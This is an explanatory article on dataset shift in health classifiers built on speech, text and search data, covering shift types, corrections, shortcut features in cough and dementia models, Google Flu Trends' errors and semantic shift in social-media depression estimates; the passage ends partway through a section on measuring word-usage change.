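# Dataset shift in health classifiers that read speech, language and behaviour

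## What dataset shift is, and why speech and text are exposed to it

A health classifier is a statistical model that uses data about a person to estimate how likely they are to have a given condition. Many classifiers now use speech and language, such as a recorded voice, a cough, a social media post, or the notes an operator types during an emergency call. They learn from examples collected at particular times and places, with particular equipment. Dataset shift is a difference between training and use in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, which is how often each combination of input and outcome occurs.

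*dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for characterising dataset shifts, describes the "silent failures" they cause, in which a system keeps producing predictions, with no warning, after the assumptions behind them have stopped being true.

### Building a health classifier

Researchers build most clinical speech models by the method that Ng, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Tutorial on Clinical Speech AI Development*. They recruit people with and without a condition and record them doing a task, such as holding a vowel, describing a picture or answering an interviewer. They label each person using, for example, a questionnaire score, a laboratory test or a clinician's diagnosis. Software converts each recording into features, which are numbers such as average pitch or pause length, or into an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents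 a word, text or recording, and similar items have similar numbers. A learning algorithm then fits a function that estimates the probability of the label from these numbers. Researchers build text models the same way, using text instead of recordings.

To act on a probability, someone must choose a threshold, and the system flags everyone who scores above it. The choice trades sensitivity, the share of true cases flagged, against specificity, the share of non-cases left unflagged.

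The diagnostic labels used to train a classifier may themselves be wrong. Ng and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which the sensitivity of Alzheimer's diagnosis ranged from 71% to 87% and its specificity from 44% to 71%. In the first five years of Parkinson's disease, the diagnosis is wrong nearly half the time. A model trained on such labels learns the diagnostic habits of the clinicians who assigned them, so a change in diagnostic practice can also be a dataset shift.

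Before release, developers measure a model's performance on a held-out test set, which contains data from people who were not used in training. This guards against a model that has merely memorised its examples, but it does little against shift, because the held-out people usually came through the same clinic, spoke into the same microphone and joined the study under the same rules as everybody else. A good result therefore shows only that the model works on similar people recorded in similar conditions.

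### Covariate, prior and concept shift

Dataset shift means that the joint distribution of the features x and the outcome y differs between training and use, so P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y). Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) chose this definition in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* after finding the same idea under half a dozen names. The joint distribution can be factored as P(y|x)P(x) or as P(x|y)P(y), and the kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

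Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the probability of the outcome for a given input stays the same. For example, a health line might offer all callers over 60 a dementia screen trained on memory-clinic recordings. The callers would be more fluent on average than the clinic patients. This is covariate shift if a caller with a given pattern of pauses and vague words is as likely to have dementia as a clinic patient with the same pattern.

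Under prior shift, the outcome becomes more or less common while the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same. For example, a respiratory infection may become more common in winter, while infected people cough as they did in summer and so do uninfected people.

Under concept shift, the same input implies a different probability of the outcome than before. In text, the obvious cause is a change in what people mean by a word. "Isolated" suggested loneliness until the COVID-19 lockdowns, when it could equally mean that someone was obeying a rule. A new microphone can also cause concept shift, though this is less obvious because it seems to change only the inputs. Ng and colleagues describe a comparison, in patients with Huntington's disease, in which shimmer (small variations in loudness from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next) differed significantly between mobile devices and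 studio microphones. If a phone adds shimmer to everybody's voice, healthy speakers will have values that used to indicate disease.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues define covariate shift and prior shift more strictly than many later authors. They use "covariate shift" only where the features cause the outcome, as when a cardholder's behaviour determines whether a payment is fraud, and "prior shift" only where the outcome causes the features. Diagnosis usually runs from outcome to features, since the disease produces the symptoms, so on their reading prior shift is the usual case in medicine. They set aside cases where both factors change at once because they considered them rarer and, at the time, impossible to solve. It is doubtful that such cases are rarer in health care, where an epidemic can change how many people are ill, who comes forward and what they talk about at the same time.

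### Telling them apart without new labels

A hypothetical classifier uses one feature, whether a recording contains long pauses. In the training data, 10% of people were ill. Long pauses appeared in 70% of recordings from ill people and 20% of those from healthy people, or 25% of all recordings. A person with long pauses therefore had a 28% chance of being ill (0.07 divided by 0.25). After release, the share of recordings with long pauses rises to 40%. Nobody has tested the new users for the illness, so the developers know nothing else about them.

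| What happened | Share of users who are ill | Chance of illness, given long pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Prior shift: the illness became more common | 40% | 70% |
| Covariate shift: more people pause, and a pause means what it did | 13.6% | 28% |
| Concept shift: an awkward app makes healthy people pause | 10% | 17.5% |

Every row fits the observed 40% exactly. A shift detector, which raises an alarm when incoming data differ from reference data, would raise the same alarm for each row.

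Even if the samples were so large that the distribution of the new inputs was known perfectly, the data alone could not distinguish prior shift from covariate shift (Tasche, 2023, *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*). Some changes also fit the wording of both definitions, so *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) counts a change as covariate shift only if the inputs typical of each outcome change as well. Telling apart the types of shift in the table requires fresh labels or outside knowledge, such as a prevalence survey or a record of when the app changed.

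### The correction for prior shift

Where there are good grounds for believing in prior shift, the repair is short. Bayes' rule, in terms of odds, reads

$$\frac{P(\text{ill}\mid x)}{P(\text{well}\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid \text{ill})}{P(x\mid \text{well})}\times\frac{P(\text{ill})}{P(\text{well})}$$

The first factor on the right is how much more typical this recording is of ill people than of well ones. Prior shift, by definition, leaves it alone. Only the last factor moves, the outcome odds in the population. Dividing the equation for use by the equation for training cancels everything that stayed put:

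$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{\pi_{use}/(1-\pi_{use})}{\pi_{train}/(1-\pi_{train})}$$

where π is the share of people who are ill. Take a predicted probability of 0.30 from a model whose training population had 10% ill, and suppose that 25% are ill now. The predicted odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. The outcome odds have gone from 0.10/0.90 to 0.25/0.75, which is a threefold rise. The new odds are therefore 1.29, and the new probability is 1.29/2.29, about 0.56. A patient who sat comfortably below a threshold of 0.5 is now above it, on the strength of the same recording.

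*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) derived the correction for any number of outcomes. One of their motives was the case-control study, in which researchers deliberately recruit half their participants from people who are ill. If a model from such a study outputs 0.80, it should output about 0.31 in a population where 10% are ill. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even the best possible classifier, with exactly the right probabilities for its training population, needs correcting after prior shift.

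The new prevalence is usually unknown. Saerens and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled data. They start from the training prevalence, correct every prediction, take the average of the corrected predictions as the new prevalence, and repeat until the estimate stops changing. They tested this on artificial data with a neural network trained on two classes of equal size. On test sets where one class made up 10%, the method estimated 14.7%. Accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% when they supplied the true prevalence.

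The loop needs reasonably accurate starting probabilities. Classifiers are often overconfident, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that their probabilities need adjusting towards the true ones. The bigger worry is that the method assumes any shift is prior shift. On the recordings with long pauses, it would estimate that 40% are ill even if the awkward app fully explained the pauses.

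### Importance weighting for covariate shift

The standard repair for covariate shift acts on the training data. Each training example receives the importance weight

$$w(x)=\frac{P_{use}(x)}{P_{train}(x)}$$

and the algorithm minimises the weighted errors. If hoarse voices make up 10% of the training set and 30% of the users, each hoarse recording counts three times over.

The ratio is undefined where P_train(x) is zero. Tasche therefore has to assume that any input possible in use was also possible in training. Using a speech model on a dialect absent from its training data violates this assumption, and reweighting the other speakers cannot replace the missing ones. *Mandoline* (2021), a paper on evaluating models under shift, treats this mismatch as one of two root causes of bad weights. The other is that developers must estimate the ratio from data, which is hard when x has many dimensions,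 as audio and text do.

Even where the ratio exists, it can vary widely between examples. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) points out that a few training examples, or just one, may get such large weights that they determine the fitted model. A common compromise is to raise the weights to a power below one, which makes them less extreme but leaves some of the shift uncorrected. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best power depends on unknown features of the problem, including how severe the shift is.

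In deep networks, the effect of importance weighting can also fade during training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tried weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights mattered early in training, but for most ratios the weighted and unweighted networks eventually became indistinguishable. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored part of the effect. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that how much returns depends on settings unrelated to the weights. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), which reran experiments of this kind on toy data and small images, reached the same conclusion. None of this work tested clinical speech, but many speech classifiers are now deep networks, so the textbook remedy is least dependable about where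 people would want to use it.

### Ranking, calibration and the fixed threshold

Whether a shift has harmed a classifier's performance depends on the measure. Balanced accuracy, which speech researchers call unweighted average recall, is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Precision is the share of flagged people who are true cases, and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision. All of these depend on the threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability, independent of any threshold, that a random case gets a higher score than a random non-case, and 0.5 is chance. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 30% of the people who score 0.30 are ill.

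If a classifier has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80% each, and prevalence rises from 10% to 25% by pure prior shift, the scores within each group stay the same, so sensitivity, specificity and AUROC do not change. Calibration fails, as calculated above. Precision rises from 31% to 57% and the F1 score from 0.44 to 0.67, even though the model has not improved. Comparing F1 scores from populations with different prevalence is therefore not very informative, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of plain accuracy.

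Suppose instead that a quieter microphone lowers every score by 0.15. The order of the patients stays the same, and so does the AUROC, but a patient who would have scored 0.60 now scores 0.45 and falls below a threshold of 0.50. The AUROC does not reflect this change because, as Flores and colleagues put it, the measure describes an ideally calibrated version of the model instead of the outputs that clinicians receive.

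A well-calibrated model can still classify people badly. A model that assigns everybody the average risk is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish ill people from healthy ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. Suppose instead that the new patients are mostly mild cases who score 0.40. If 40% of people with that score are ill, the probabilities are right, but a threshold of 0.50 misses every ill person among them. Conversely, an overconfident model can put everyone on the correct side of the threshold while getting the probabilities badly wrong.

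### Illness, speaker, room and device in one signal

A blood test isolates one substance, but a voice recording mixes the effects of illness with those of the speaker's age, sex and accent, the room's echo, the microphone, the compression software and the subject of conversation. The learning algorithm receives all of these together. Ng and colleagues collect evidence on how much the equipment contributes. One comparison of smartphones with laptops found drastic differences in voice quality measures and in the higher formants, the resonances that distinguish vowels. Pitch was more consistent in a comparison of mobile devices with studio microphones. Noise affects measures of language even less, since modern speech recognition tolerates it. Text also reflects things other than illness, such as the topic of the week, the writer's dialect and the template of a form.

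Small datasets make the problem worse. Studies of dementia often have tens to hundreds of minutes of speech, while one popular feature set describes each recording with more than 6,000 numbers. That leaves large regions of possible inputs with no training data, where the model's predictions are guesses. Ng and colleagues call these regions blind spots. They also report that across 59 speech classifiers for Alzheimer's disease, accuracy was lower in the larger datasets, although more data should raise it. They attribute this to leaks between training and test data and to publishing only the models that did well.

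With so many measurements and so few people, an irrelevant measurement will often separate the groups. A shortcut feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unconnected with the illness. Researchers also call reliance on such features the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu and colleagues (2024) split the Pitt corpus, a standard set of dementia recordings, into the participant's speech, the interviewer's speech and silence. The silence alone was enough to classify the recordings with nearly 100% accuracy.

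*All I Hear is Noise* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) repeated the exercise on five other research datasets. It scored models by weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes in proportion to their size. On TORGO, a dataset of slurred speech, models scored 0.90 with embeddings of the non-speech segments and 0.87 with embeddings of the full recordings. On UCLASS, which contains only people who stutter, a model identified the recording site from non-speech audio with a score of 0.89. Results on the two Parkinson's datasets were closer to what one would hope. Removing the speech lowered the scores from 0.75 to 0.65 and from 0.74 to 0.46, although with ordinary acoustic features the score on one of the datasets hardly fell.

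These numbers are rough. TORGO has 15 speakers, so testing on a fifth of them means testing on three people, and the "silence" may still contain breathing or speech too weak for the software to detect. The TORGO predictions relied on loudness, which suggests differences in microphone distance. After Jouaiti and Ma equalised the loudness, the model still scored 0.83, now relying mainly on variation in a vowel resonance and in the shape of the sound spectrum. A recording can contain both shortcuts and symptoms, and a good score does not show how much the model relies on each.

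Recruitment can introduce a shortcut into the data before recording begins. If a study enrols people according to their symptoms, a classifier may learn symptoms, age or gender as stand-ins for infection. *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (2022) describes this danger for COVID-19.

*Why ML-based cough models do not generalize* (Zhang, Teijeiro and colleagues, 2026) shows clearly what a shortcut does. It tested tuberculosis cough classifiers on three existing research datasets, none of them from a system in live use. In one dataset, CODA, each country had its own recording devices and its own rate of tuberculosis. The researchers rebuilt the winning model from a public competition on CODA and compared its output across countries, separately for people with and without the disease. In both groups, the average predicted probability rose with the country's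 tuberculosis rate. The slope was 1.20 for people without the disease and 1.30 for people with it, and the country's rate accounted for 95% and 89% of the variation between countries, respectively. In effect, the model identified the country from its recording equipment, and its predictions followed the local prevalence. With a single fixed threshold, it would flag nearly everybody in a high-prevalence country and nearly nobody in a low-prevalence one. A more cautious design, which balanced the training data by country as well as by diagnosis, cut the slope to 0.33 in both groups.

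The best network's AUROC fell from 0.76 on its own Zambian data to 0.58 on CODA, though it was 0.74 on one set of deliberate coughs. Because the Zambian researchers had often recorded the same person on several devices at once, Zhang and colleagues could isolate the effect of the device. Models trained on a single phone scored 0.655, 0.675 and 0.725 on an audio recorder that was not used in training. A model trained on all three phones scored 0.732, clearly better than the average single-phone model but barely better than the best one. For comparison, they fitted a logistic regression to age, sex, HIV status, symptoms and a few other clinical facts. Its AUROC fell from 0.75 in Zambia to 0.65 and 0.66 on the other two datasets. This model used no sound, so its drop shows that the patients differed too, but its performance varied less across datasets than that of the audio models.

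## Google Flu Trends: predicting flu from search words

Google Flu Trends was a public website that estimated flu levels from Google searches. It launched in the United States in November 2008, spread to 29 countries and stopped publishing in August 2015. Unlike the cough models above, it was in live use when its accuracy fell. It made estimates for whole populations instead of individual patients. It used the share of a region's searches that concerned flu to estimate the share of doctor visits there that were for influenza-like illness, meaning flu symptoms whether or not a laboratory has confirmed the virus.

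The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) calculates the official figure for that percentage from data supplied by a network of doctors and publishes it one to two weeks late. Google's estimate was about a day behind.

### Choosing 45 searches from 50 million

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, described the method in *Nature* in February 2009. They took the 50 million most common US searches, counted each one week by week from 2003 to 2008, and divided the count by all searches made in the same place that week. For each search on its own, they then fitted

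$$\text{logit}(I(t)) = \alpha\,\text{logit}(Q(t)) + \varepsilon$$

where I(t) is the official percentage of visits in week t, Q(t) is the search's share of all searches, logit(p) is ln(p/(1−p)), α is a fitted coefficient and ε is the error. They repeated this in nine regions, which came to 450 million models.

The researchers ranked the searches by how well each model's estimates correlated with official figures in weeks left out of the fitting. They then added up the shares of the top-ranked searches and found that using the top 45 gave the best fit. All 45 appeared to concern flu or related illness. Among the next 55 searches, 19 had nothing to do with flu, including some about high school basketball. Accuracy dropped steeply once the sum included the 81st search, "oscar nominations".

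The final model used the combined share of the 45 searches and one coefficient for the whole country. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.90 with the official figures in the weeks used for fitting and 0.97 in 42 later weeks from 2007 and 2008.

### The seasonal trap

High school basketball ranked so high because its season coincides with the flu season. A search can score very well this way without containing any information about flu. Suppose the official flu figure is the sum of a regular winter cycle S and the departures from it D, such as an early peak or a bad year, and that S and D are uncorrelated. A search that follows the cycle exactly, and nothing else, has a correlation with flu of

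$$\text{corr}(S,\,S+D)=\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(S)}{\text{Var}(S)+\text{Var}(D)}}$$

If the cycle accounts for 81% of the variation, the correlation is 0.90.

The method's checks offered limited protection against searches that merely followed the seasons. Ginsberg and colleagues favoured searches that matched flu in all nine regions, which weeds out local coincidences but not seasonal ones, because all nine regions have winter at the same time. Testing on a later winter doesn't help either, because seasonal searches, such as those about school basketball, rise again that winter. The CDC supplied no figures outside the flu season, so the researchers left those weeks out of the fitting. They had only 128 weeks per region, from four winters, to choose among 50 million candidate searches.

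Medical search terms can also track the season rather than flu itself. People get bronchitis and pneumonia in winter for many reasons besides flu, and searches about such complications were the largest topic among the 45. More flu in winter causes such a model little trouble, because under prior shift the searches rise along with the cases. But when an outbreak comes in another season, flu rises and the winter searches do not, so the same volume of searches now corresponds to more flu than before, which is concept shift. Any health model trained on a few years of data can have the same problem if its outcome follows the calendar, as mood and daily routine do.

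### The missed wave of 2009

A new strain of H1N1 influenza, known as swine flu, reached the United States in spring 2009. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, measured the wave by adding up each week's rise in the percentage of visits above its expected baseline. The total was 10.3 percentage points in the official data and 0.3 in Google's live estimates. In New York City, where the spring wave was larger than any other epidemic that decade, the totals were 55.5 and 1.3.

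In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, a 2011 paper from Google and the CDC, Cook, Conrad and colleagues traced much of the shortfall to searches about flu complications, which had made up 42% of the search volume in the model. Searches for "symptoms of flu" kept pace with doctor visits during the pandemic, while "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" fell well behind. People may also use different search words when they catch flu in summer. Changes in behaviour affected the official figure too, because in the first weeks people with mild symptoms went to the doctor more readily than usual.

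On 24 September 2009, Google began using a revised model refitted with data from the first months of the pandemic. It used about 160 searches instead of about 40. Searches about flu symptoms made up 69% of the volume, up from 8%, and searches about complications fell to 6%.

For the first wave, Cook and colleagues report a correlation with official figures of 0.95 for the revised model and 0.29 for the original. This comparison favours the revised model because Google had fitted it to data from those weeks. The second wave is a fairer test because most of it came after the fitting period. In that wave, the revised model's root mean square error (a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses) was 0.7 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the original. By Olson and colleagues' measure, the revised model still captured only 74% of the autumn wave.

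The correlation of 0.29 is not robust. Cook and colleagues calculated it after leaving out two weeks of intense media attention. Olson and colleagues, who mention no such exclusion and used a slightly shorter period, found that the original model's estimates explained 91% of the variation in the official figures, which implies a correlation of about 0.95. Both papers report that the estimates were far too low. Correlation does not depend on scale, so estimates that rise and fall in the right weeks can have a correlation of 0.95 with the official figures while being too small by a factor of thirty.

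### Two years of overestimates

The revised model later made the opposite error and overestimated flu. In the week of 13 January 2013, it estimated that 10.56% of doctor visits were for flu-like illness, while the CDC reported 4.52%, according to *Google Disease Trends*, the company's own account by Copeland, Romano and colleagues. Olson and colleagues found that the model's estimate of the epidemic's size over the whole 2012–13 season was 2.68 times the official one. The model also signalled the start of the epidemic eight weeks early and its peak three weeks late.

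Google had begun overestimating flu well before that winter. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, a 2014 analysis by Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, reports that Google's estimate was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. At the start of 2012 it was about 65% above the official figure. Because there was little flu at the time, the gap was only 1.1 percentage points and drew little attention.

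Google blamed heavy news coverage of the 2012–13 season, which Copeland and colleagues argue led worried but healthy people to search for flu. The system had spike detectors to remove sudden surges in a search term, but Google had built them for news stories that fade within three to seven days, so they missed a surge that lasted the whole season. One good piece of evidence that publicity can change the inputs comes from 2008, when *The New York Times* printed one of the model's search terms and traffic on that term rose immediately.

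Lazer and colleagues doubt that news coverage was the main cause of the errors. The errors were already proportionally large in 2011–12, before the coverage Google pointed to. They also think it unlikely that coverage in 2012–13 exceeded that of the bird flu scare of 2005–06 or the 2009 pandemic, when the revised model did relatively well. However, Google had fitted the revised model to data that included the bird flu scare and the pandemic's first wave, which weakens this second argument.

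They suspect changes to the search engine instead. In June 2011 Google began suggesting further searches alongside its results, and in February 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Someone who looks up flu and then clicks on a suggested search for flu treatments makes two searches instead of one, which would raise the model's estimate even if no more people were ill. The long run of overestimates started in August 2011, which fits this explanation but is only circumstantial evidence. Google never published the full list of search terms, so outsiders could not check which of them had become more common.

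Overfitting is the remaining possible explanation, but the errors look more like the result of people searching more per case of flu, whether because of the news or the search page. With so many candidate searches and so few winters, some terms were bound to fit the past by chance, and the revised model did perform worse in live use. Nationally, it explained 94% of the variation in official figures during its fitting period and 73% afterwards. But chance matches should produce errors in both directions, and these errors nearly all went one way. Within the 2012–13 season, the estimates also rose and fell closely with the official figures, but were roughly twice as high.

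A table in Google's account partly separates the causes of the error. For the week of 13 January 2013, the live model's estimate was 6.0 percentage points too high. The same model retrained on data up to 2012 would have been 3.7 points too high. Retraining would correct for lasting changes in search habits that were already visible by then, so a stale model probably explains about two-fifths of the error. With elastic net, a regression method that gives each search its own weight and shrinks the weights towards zero, the excess fell to 1.3 points. Much of the error therefore came from adding all the searches together under a single coefficient, which let a surge in a few popular terms raise the whole estimate. Google's engineers ran these comparisons after the season, when they knew the actual flu levels, so the gains in live use might have been smaller.

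Google's accounts of how often it updated its models also conflict. Cook and colleagues wrote in 2011 that Google updated them every year. Copeland and colleagues wrote that Google had reviewed the US model each year but had not updated it since 2009, because the model was performing well.

### Refitting every week against official counts

Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, tackled both the single coefficient and the stale fit. ARGO stands for "autoregression with Google search data". Its equation is

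$$y_t=c+\sum_{k=1}^{52}a_k\,y_{t-k}+\sum_{m=1}^{100}b_m\,s_{m,t}+\varepsilon_t$$

where y is the logit of the official flu percentage, s_m is the logarithm of the volume of search term m, and c, a and b are fitted. The first sum contains the official figures for the past 52 weeks, which tell the model about recent flu and the usual season. The second contains this week's volume for 100 search terms, each with its own weight.

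Every week, the researchers refitted all the weights using only the previous 104 weeks of data. There were more weights than weeks, so they added a penalty on the size of the weights that sets most of them to exactly zero. On average, 14 search terms kept a nonzero weight. If a term stops tracking flu, its weight shrinks over the following weeks without anyone having to find out why it stopped.

ARGO was tested on past data from March 2009 to July 2015. For each estimate, it was given official reports only up to the week before. The table shows each method's root mean square error divided by the error from repeating last week's official figure. A value below 1 means the method had a smaller error than repeating that figure.

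| Method | Whole period | 2009 H1N1 outbreak | 2012–13 season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 2.22 | 0.77 | 4.45 |
| Official figures from the past three weeks | 0.96 | 0.81 | 1.19 |
| Google Flu Trends plus those three figures | 0.91 | 0.58 | 1.28 |
| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

Over the whole period, ARGO's error was about 0.21 percentage points, compared with about 0.77 for Google Flu Trends. Repeating last week's number would have been more accurate than Google's estimates, although the comparison somewhat favors this simple rule because official reports can take longer than a week to arrive. Searches do not explain the whole gap between ARGO and the model with three official figures, because ARGO also had a full year of official figures from which to learn the seasonal pattern.

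ARGO still made errors when conditions first changed. It underestimated the start of the 2009 outbreak, but its estimates were corrected the following week as the model shifted weight from past flu figures to searches. In 2012–13 it missed the peak by one week, while Google Flu Trends missed it by about four.

Yang and colleagues also showed that searches can match flu data simply because both are seasonal. They used Google Correlate, a tool that listed the searches best matching a given series of numbers. When they entered flu data up to March 2009, the list included "basketball standings" and "march vacation". When they extended the data to May 2010, which included the out-of-season outbreak, most of the listed searches were related to flu.

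### The end of the service and later search-based surveillance

Google launched a retrained model for the 2013–14 season. Lazer and colleagues found that its estimates were too high in 23 of 31 weeks and overshot the peak by about 30%. Its average error was 0.211 percentage points, hardly better than the 0.233 from a model that used only earlier CDC reports and the time of year. A model that combined Google's estimates, earlier CDC reports, the time of year and Google's own recent errors had an average error of 0.085. The national difference was not statistically significant because thirty weeks was too short a period, but the difference across the country's regions was significant.

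Google adopted the same principle in October 2014, when *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* (Stefansen, 2014) announced a US model that would take in official figures as the season went on. The model ran for one season. *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (Google, 2015) then announced that the company would stop running its own website and let research institutions build models from the data. The recipients included Columbia University, Boston Children's Hospital and the CDC. Google told MobiHealthNews that the decision did not reflect a loss of confidence in the data's accuracy (*Google Flu Trends website shuts down*).

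Researchers outside those institutions mostly rely on Google Trends, a public tool that reports the relative popularity of a search from a sample of all searches. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (Djorno, Santillana and Yang, 2025) lists changes to Google's data collection in 2011, 2016 and 2022. The tool reports a zero when a search is too rare to report without endangering privacy, and in early 2024 the number of zeros in the paper's data rose by 40%, with no change in flu to explain it. In a model trained on the earlier data, the new zeros would count as a fall in interest.

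Djorno and colleagues cleaned the search data before using them to forecast US flu hospitalisations. They grouped related searches so that the totals rose above the privacy threshold, smoothed the series using only past values, and removed long-term trends. They tested the forecasts on past data. Forecasts using raw search data were less accurate than forecasts using none. The cleaned data improved accuracy by 58% nationally and 24% at state level.

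*Compressing Search with Language Models* (2024) summarised all searches as embeddings instead of picking search terms. Its flu estimates matched or beat those of more complex combinations of models.

In England, *Evaluating Google Trends as a proxy for symptom incidence* compared searches with symptoms reported in a community survey during the winter of 2023–24. The survey avoids relying on doctor visits, which depend on who decides to seek care. The searches matched the survey in the timing, shape and number of peaks, and grew at similar rates. But the two series were on different scales, so the study could not test whether searches reflect the size of an outbreak, which is what Google Flu Trends got wrong. In Macao, *Predicting influenza trends in the context of post-COVID immunity gaps in Macao* found that the strongest early indicator of flu was the search term "cold". The term may well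 be useful, but people would search for it more often every winter, with or without flu.

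## Depression estimates from social media during COVID-19

Official flu figures, published a week or two later, revealed the errors of Google Flu Trends, but depression has no such weekly count. When lockdowns began in March 2020, doctors warned of a mental health crisis, and researchers tried to measure it by running text classifiers over social media posts. In *The Problem of Semantic Shift in Longitudinal Monitoring of Social Media*, Harrigian and Dredze (2022) asked whether classifiers trained on posts from earlier years could measure the change in mental health. Using archived posts rather than a live system, they tested accuracy on later labelled posts, then applied the classifiers to unlabelled posts from 2019 and 2020.

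### Conflicting estimates for spring 2020

Harrigian and Dredze review earlier results, including a neural classifier's estimate that depression among general Reddit users rose by more than 50% after the pandemic began. In *Quantifying the Effects of COVID-19 on Mental Health Support Forums*, Biester, Matton and colleagues (2020) compared the number of people who posted in Reddit's support forums each day from March to May 2020 with a forecast fitted to the previous three years. More people than forecast posted in the anxiety forum, but fewer posted in the forums for depression and suicidal thoughts. Both results could be true, since people can become depressed without posting in a support forum.

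Tabak and Purver (2020), in *Temporal Mental Health Dynamics on Social Media*, classified individual tweets from five European countries. The share of tweets flagged as depressed rose in the UK between the start of Italy's lockdown and the start of its own, and more than doubled in Italy during the first days of lockdown. The classifier behind these figures was weak. On British tweets from before the pandemic, it flagged 31% of those by people who had disclosed a diagnosis and 6% of those by everybody else. The share of tweets it flags is

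$$q=\pi\,\text{Se}+(1-\pi)(1-\text{Sp})$$

where π is the share of tweets by diagnosed people, Se is the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. With π at 8%, as in the British data, q is 8.0%, and about two-thirds of the flagged tweets come from people with no disclosed diagnosis. If a change of topic raised the false alarm rate from 6% to 9%, q would rise to 10.8%. The "rate of depression" would go up by a third without anybody becoming depressed.

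Some of Tabak and Purver's examples point to this problem. Their classifier gave a depression probability close to 1 to a tweet advertising handmade wooden bowls, whose maker mentioned having overcome depression. The estimated British rate also jumped by more than 50% on Christmas Day and fell back the next day. They found this encouraging, because other researchers have described a Christmas depression. But depressive episodes last for weeks, so a one-day spike more likely reflects what people write about at Christmas.

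*Robust language-based mental health assessments in time and space through social media* (Mangalik, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2023) used far more data, about a billion tweets by two million Americans, and also found that depression rose during 2020. Its weekly national depression scores correlated at 0.39 with sadness reported to the polling company Gallup, and its anxiety scores at 0.68 with reported worry. The comparison covered only 22 weeks, and it cannot confirm a rise from 2019 to 2020 because Gallup's panel has no data from before March 2020, as *Inferring Effects of Major Events through Discontinuity Forecasting of Population Anxiety* (2025) points out.

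Evidence from outside social media was mixed. In a June 2020 survey by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 10.7% of respondents said they had thought about suicide in the previous 30 days, about twice the expected share. Yet suicide rates stayed level or fell that year. Harrigian and Dredze add that the overall figure combined a fall among white Americans with a rise among ethnic and racial minorities.

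### Familiar words in new contexts

One possible reason for the disagreement is semantic shift, a change in how people use a word. Harrigian and Dredze looked for words that people with depression had used unusually often in older posts and whose use had since changed. The table gives the most common context of six such words in each year.

| Word | Context in 2019 | Context in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
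| panic | fear | panic buying, misinformation |
| isolated | feeling detached | quarantine |
| vulnerable | an emotion | people at high risk from the virus |
| cuts | physical | economic |
| strain | discomfort or pressure | a strain of the virus |
| doctors | personal experience | frontline workers and protective equipment |

News can have the same effect without a pandemic. Mentions of "suicide" rose sharply in August 2019 because people were discussing the death of the financier Jeffrey Epstein.

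In concept shift, people use an old word for a new idea, as with "strain", but the classifier keeps the weight it learned from the old use. The classifier also has no weight for new words, such as slang for hopelessness, so it misses whatever they convey. Harrigian and Dredze distinguish both cases from a change of topic, in which words keep their meanings but people talk about different things.

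A change of topic can be just as harmful. Biester and colleagues found that words about movement became rarer in the anxiety and depression forums in spring 2020, presumably because people were travelling less. If a classifier had learned that people who rarely write about going out are more likely to be depressed, it would raise its estimate for nearly everybody during a lockdown, even though "walk" and "drive" had kept their meanings. The same problem may affect *Monitoring Depression Trend on Twitter during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), which reported that signals of depression increased as people talked more about COVID-19. The increase could reflect distress, the new topic or both.

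### Detecting semantic shift from a word's neighbours

A classifier's vocabulary contains thousands of words, too many to check by hand for changes in use, so Harrigian and Dredze used a measure from Gonen, Jawahar and colleagues (2021), in *Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change*. An algorithm learns separate word embeddings for each period from the contexts in which words appear. The two sets of embeddings cannot be compared directly, because each training run arranges its space differently. The usual remedy is to rotate one space until every word lies as near as possible to its own position in the other. This makes changes in use harder to detect, because it also pulls together the two positions of words whose use has changed.

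Gonen and colleagues compare each word's neighbours instead. In the version that Harrigian and Dredze used, the stability of a word w is

$$S(w)=\frac{|N_1(w)\cap N_2(w)|}{k}$$

where N₁(w) and N₂(w) are the k words closest to w in periods 1 and 2. The score is 1 if all the neighbours are the same and 0 if none are.

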